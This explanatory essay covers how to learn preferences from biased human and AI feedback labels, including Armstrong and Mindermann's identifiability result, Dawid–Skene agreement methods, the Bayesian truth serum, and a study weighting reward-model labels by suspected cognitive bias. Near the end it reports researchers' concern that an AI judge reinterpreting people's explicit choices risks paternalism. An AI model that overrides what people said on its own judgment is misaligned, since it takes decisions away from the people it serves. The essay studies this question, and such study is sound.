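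Monitoring the ratings gives an earlier but more ambiguous warning. The company would immediately see that the average had fallen from 7 to 6, but worse answers could also cause that drop. If the answers had become worse but users judged them as before, the old line would still be right, and refitting it on a small sample would only add noise. The chatbot's developers now treat a reward-model win rate above 65%, or any large disagreement between their two reward models, as a danger sign. These checks would have flagged version 12, but the developers set the limit after seeing that version fail, so it has had little independent testing.

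To tell whether the raters or the answers have changed, the company could ask its raters to judge the same set of old answer pairs every few months, mixed in with new ones. If their choices on the old pairs shift, the raters have changed. If those choices hold steady while the gap between raters and experts widens on new pairs, the answers have changed in a way that the raters handle badly.

The experts read the new answers too, and may also be misled by them. Wen and colleagues could measure their judges' errors only because they had more reliable checks. They had verdicts from three to five readers with no time limit for each question about a story, and an average of 34 tests for each program. A developer whose experts have only a few minutes per answer could refit the correction every month and still miss the growing error, because the raters and the experts would make the same mistakes.

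## When there is no ground truth

The checks described so far compare labels with something more reliable, such as a later result or an expert with more time. Sometimes a developer has only a record of which answers people chose. Judgmental bootstrapping works on such a record, but it also copies the biases those people share. To remove a bias, the developer has to know which influences on the choices are mistakes, and they can't learn that from the choices alone.

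### Three explanations for the same choices

Suppose a rater's choices fit this equation perfectly:

log-odds of choosing A over B = 1 × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) + 0.4 (if A is longer) − 0.4 (if B is longer)

The rater picks the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | What the rater values | How the rater chooses | What the developer should do |
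|---|---|---|---|
| A taste for length | Accuracy, and length a little | Usually picks the answer they value more | Leave the labels alone |
| A length bias | Accuracy only | The same, but length adds an unwanted 0.4 | Remove the 0.4 |
| Choosing against their own values | Inaccuracy, and brevity a little | Usually picks the answer they value less | Reverse every label |

The last explanation is implausible, but it predicts the same probability as the other two for every pair of answers, so collecting more labels would not show which of the three is right.

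Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proved a similar result for a model in which judges may not notice everything that matters:

log-odds of a choice = default + attention × (difference in value)

The value here is what the judge would conclude after considering all the relevant information. The default covers influences such as format or position. An analyst can choose any values and any levels of attention and still fit the data exactly by setting the default to whatever is left over.

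Even without defaults, an analyst can't separate attention from value. Log-odds of 0.2 could mean that two answers differ in value by only 0.2 and judges fully notice the difference. They could also mean that one answer is better by 2 because the other contains a subtle error, to which judges give a tenth of their attention. A standard reward model treats both as a small difference in quality.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

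Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general the problem is. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the forecasting researcher.) They treat behaviour as the result of a reward, which represents what a person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. Skill, mistakes and biases all belong to the planner:

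planner(reward) = behaviour

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so more observation can't help. Even then, the behaviour is compatible with any reward, because the person's planner, the process that turns a reward into behaviour, could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. An AI that acts on the wrong reward could do great harm. Whatever the AI does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

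Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Since every explanation that fits must reproduce the behaviour, none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three useless explanations are hardly more complex than that:

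- The person values nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always does what they value most.
- The person values doing anything else, and always does what they value least.

A preference for simplicity would favour these explanations, because each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code. Such a preference also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite, because reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. This is why the table includes a rater who chooses against their own values.

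The last step is to argue that a reasonable explanation is more complex than the useless ones, because it would have to include how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The behaviour includes the prices people offered, but not the prices they would have offered without the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann call this last step a conjecture. Even if it is wrong, simplicity still can't rule out the reversed explanation.

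The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. But they would need to know that explanation already. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't solve the problem either.

People judge one another's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but an analyst can add them.

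### Assumptions that make the problem solvable

Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that people choose rationally might infer that the student wanted to miss it, while one who knows that people underestimate how long work takes would infer that the student wanted to finish.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the bias from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the analyst knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

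One experiment simulated people moving around a grid with good and bad squares. Some put too much weight on immediate rewards, some planned only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network learned how they planned and inferred which squares they valued. The score is the share of the maximum reward earned by acting on those inferred values.

| What the analyst assumes | Average score |
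|---|---|
| The person always takes the best action | 67% |
| The person takes better actions more often | 80% |
| Unknown bias, but known values in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |
| Unknown bias, but close to rational | 86% |
| Unknown bias, with neither further assumption | 3% |

The last row shows the identification problem in practice. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was an imprecise planner. For a fully rational person, exact calculation scored 98%, and the network trained on known values scored 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias and suggested combining data with what psychologists already know. Their test used no real people, who may have different biases in different tasks.

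A known bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to get the reward they prefer, so their choice does show it.

The developer could create cases with known values for the rater who favours long answers by taking good answers and adding sentences that repeat their content. If the rater still picks the longer version 60% of the time, and behaves the same way with other answers, a length bias is the better explanation. This works only if the developer is right that the rater doesn't value repetition.

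Recording how long judges take to choose can also help. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who compared the angles of two bars. Their choices indicated almost nothing about the size of the difference, but their response times varied with it, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times might therefore help separate close comparisons from ones where judges missed something, though nobody has shown this for judgments of AI answers.

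### Changing something that shouldn't matter

A developer can also change a feature that everyone agrees is irrelevant and see whether the choice changes. The order of the answers is the easiest example. Suppose judges pick answer A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0, so

lead of A = (0.85 + 0) / 2 = 0.42

advantage of coming first = (0.85 − 0) / 2 = 0.42

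Without the effect of position, answer A would win about 60% of the time. The developer can calculate this without outcome data, but it does require agreement that position is not a reason to prefer an answer. The same method works for a name that shouldn't affect a hiring recommendation, or for two wordings of the same fact.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses similar changes to estimate how far to trust a decision by a panel of AI judges. But a rater who adds 0.4 for length will do so whichever response comes first, so the test will not detect this bias.

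Asking judges to check their own choices may not settle the question either. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped annotators' recorded preferences, and the annotators did not notice. If people don't notice that a choice isn't theirs, their explanations for it are weak evidence about what they value.

Some biases can be detected only by changing what happens to the judge. Suppose a product works 60% of the time, but a user remembers a quarter of its failures as successes. The user then remembers a success rate of 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 70%. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Observation to Intervention* that this user's choices look exactly like those of an unbiased user whose product works 70% of the time.

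The proposed test deliberately makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while one with a strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test can't detect a user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, because that user also gives up. A company could also hardly run the test on its customers, because that would mean giving them bad advice.

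### Looking for contradictions

A developer can also check whether the judges' choices are consistent with one another. Suppose answer A is best, B is second and C is worst, but judges notice the difference between B and C most easily. In this example, adapted from Xing, the log-odds are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C and 1.0 for B over C. The better answer wins most comparisons in every pair, but if each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first.

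The developer can detect this problem by adding the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A. If each answer has a single score, the sum must be zero. Here it is 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.0.

Xing looked for such contradictions in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. The contradictions made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). Uneven attention could explain the excess, but so could pooling votes from different voters and prompts.

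This check can miss a length bias completely. If every long answer gets the same undeserved bonus, the bonuses cancel around the circle and the choices look perfectly consistent.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If several judges label the same pairs, their agreement can reveal how accurate each one is, under certain assumptions. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method for estimating this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for medical records, where the true answer was often unavailable.

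In the simplest case, either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and judges err equally often in both directions. If their errors are independent, then for any two judges

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × accuracy of one − 1) × (2 × accuracy of the other − 1)

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ann and Cal on 66%, and Ben and Cal on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For Ann,

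(2 × accuracy − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so her accuracy is 90%. Ben's is 80% and Cal's is 70%. The full method allows different error rates for different kinds of answer. It starts with a guess at the true labels, estimates each judge's error rates from them, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats.

Even here, a second set of accuracies (10%, 20% and 30%) fits the agreement rates equally well, so the analyst has to assume that judges are usually right. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation.

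Shared bias is a more serious problem. Suppose three judges ignore quality and each pick the longer answer 90% of the time, so that any two of them agree on 82% of pairs, as in an earlier example. The formula gives 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64, so each judge appears to be 90% accurate. But the longer answer is better in only half of the pairs, so their real accuracy is 50%. The method has estimated how often they pick the longer answer, because that is what they agree about.

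*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a severe case of shared error among AI judges. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the panel carried about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

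The majority vote of the panel of models was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently. Across four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of this gap.

Newer methods are designed to model the shared error. *CARE* (2026) includes hidden factors, such as wordiness, that can influence all the judges at once. *JABER* (2026) allows that judges may agree either because the label is right or because they share a bias. But an analyst who finds two hidden factors in the judgments still needs a reason to call one quality and the other bias.

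Medical statisticians have had the same difficulty with diagnostic tests that make similar mistakes. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which had related errors. Standard checks identified the related pair only 10–12% of the time, and 50–65% of the time they wrongly suggested that the other two were related.

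Knowing the truth for a few cases can help here too. Paul Albert and Lori Dodd found it nearly impossible to tell from test results alone which errors were related, according to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health. Once they knew the truth for even a small percentage of cases, their estimates hardly depended on what they assumed about the errors.

All of these methods need several judgments of each pair.

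### The Bayesian truth serum

Some methods also ask judges what other people will say. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed one for questions that have no checkable answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score is

score = ln(actual share giving your answer / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. People also earn points for predicting accurately.

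Suppose 60% of judges prefer a long answer and 40% a short one, but the predicted shares were 75% and 25%. Those who chose the short answer score ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47, and those who chose the long one score ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. The short answer scores higher because it was more common than people predicted.

Honesty is rewarded because people treat their own opinion as evidence about others. Someone who prefers short answers will give a higher estimate of how many people share that preference than someone who prefers long answers will. They should therefore expect the preference for short answers to be more common than the group predicts, even if only a minority holds it.

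*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which didn't exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the fake ones, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful.

This scoring method could discourage judges from clicking at random or giving the answer they think an employer wants. But it rewards sincere answers even when they are wrong. A judge who thinks a padded answer is better gets the highest expected score by saying so.

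A variant treats the surprisingly common answer, the one chosen more often than judges predicted, as correct. This can overcome a shared bias if some judges recognize it. Suppose 60% of judges prefer a long answer because of its padding and predict that 85% will choose it. The other 40% notice the padding but expect many to miss it, so they predict 60%. The average prediction is 75%, but only 60% choose the long answer, so the method picks the short one. If no judge is aware of the bias, predictions will tend to match the votes and the method won't correct it. When the choice is a matter of taste, as with a birthday poem, a surprisingly common preference isn't more correct than any other.

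The original theory also assumes a very large group whose members start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the score in training, cites a proof that honesty may not be the best strategy in a group of three. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) trains AI models with a related method and calls the assumption that people start from the same beliefs the biggest barrier to using that method in practice.

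### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes to compare people who use a rating scale differently. Everyone rates the same few examples as well as their own case. For example, two customers of the support company might each give their answer a 7 and also rate three sample answers.

| | Poor sample | Decent sample | Excellent sample | Own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict customer | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
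| Generous customer | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

The strict customer rates their own answer above the decent sample, and the generous customer rates theirs below it. The company can therefore treat the strict customer's 7 as the higher rating without knowing how either problem turned out.

This assumes that both customers understand the samples in the same way and rate them by the same standards they apply to their own answers. A customer who rates strangers' answers generously but their own harshly would violate the second assumption. The method also corrects only for how people use the scale, so if both customers overrate length, an answer will still look too good next to shorter samples. Vignettes add little to ordinary preference labels, because a judge's generosity already cancels out when they compare two answers directly.

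### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

A developer can also build assumptions about bias into the reward model. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusted the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's choice was likely to match their real preferences. The resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, May 2026) later made the adjustment depend on the answer the annotator chose.

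They multiply the difference between two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry model by a rationality parameter, β, which is separate from the training penalty with the same symbol. At β = 0 the choice is random, and a larger β means that people pick the better answer more reliably. Horter and colleagues have an AI judge estimate the chance D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

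The threshold θ determines which choices count as suspect, and k determines how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. At the start of training, one trusted label has more influence than three suspect labels combined (0.95 against 0.15). Because β varies between labels, it can change which answer wins, which a single β for all labels could never do.

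The study used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. One had 205 questions on eight biases, and the other, CogBias, had about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. A typical question describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second. We can tell this is wrong without knowing anything about Linda, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

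The researchers used synthetic preference labels instead of human judgments. For each question, they paired a correct answer with a biased one and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They then trained a small language model on these labels and tested how often it gave the correct answer.

| Model | CogBias | Smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the biased labels | 42.4% | about 41% |
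| Trained with a fixed β | about 2% | about 9–10% |
| Trained with a β that varies | 67.6% | 49.2% |

On the smaller dataset, the improvement over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant, since the test had only 21 questions. The gain on CogBias was large, and the model's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, hardly changed.

The method depended on how well the AI judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with training at a fixed β. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used known answers to choose k and θ, and on CogBias they used 20 labelled examples per bias to correct the judge where it tended to get the direction wrong.

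The experiment therefore shows that an AI judge can keep errors it can recognise out of the reward, but not that a developer can discover unknown biases from choices. The fixed and random values of β were also weak baselines. A stronger one would be to train on the AI judge's own choices instead of the simulated labels.

Horter and colleagues worry that letting an AI overrule what people explicitly said risks paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. They add that people take shortcuts in these situations to save time and effort, which an AI has less need to do.

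### When people disagree about what counts as a bias

That defence is strong for the question about Linda, where a wrong answer breaks a rule that almost everyone accepts, but it is weaker when people dispute the rule. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky's study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

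Moral questions are harder still. Suppose a user asks an assistant where to give $1,000. One answer recommends a local children's hospice, and the other a charity abroad that would probably save a child's life. Both describe the charities accurately, and most judges prefer the first.

Some people would call this a bias. A child's life matters as much in one country as in another, and many of the judges would say so if asked directly. They may have chosen the hospice because they could picture it, and barely thought about the child they would never meet. People have often defended indifference to outsiders as loyalty to their own community. A developer who trains a model on these labels will pass the same neglect on to everyone who asks it for advice.

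Others would call this preference for helping people nearby a value. The judges may understand what the money could do abroad and still believe they owe more to their neighbours. Few people think parents are wrong to spend more on their own children than on strangers'. The claim that distance shouldn't matter is itself a moral position, and no psychological experiment can establish it. Developers who "correct" the labels replace the judges' morality with their own, and users may never find out.

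Tests can settle part of this dispute. If the judges change their choice when the same facts appear in a different order, both sides should distrust the labels. If they change it after reading more about what each charity does, their first choice was partly due to missing information. But some judges will keep their preference through every such test, and the two sides' remaining disagreement is then about ethics.

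Asking the judges what they would want on reflection doesn't fully solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values, so whoever designs the reflection process can influence the result.

The developer could instead reward answers that describe both charities fairly and leave the choice to the user. Many people on both sides could accept that for a question about donations. It works less well when the user asks for a single recommendation, or when an AI agent has to spend the money itself.
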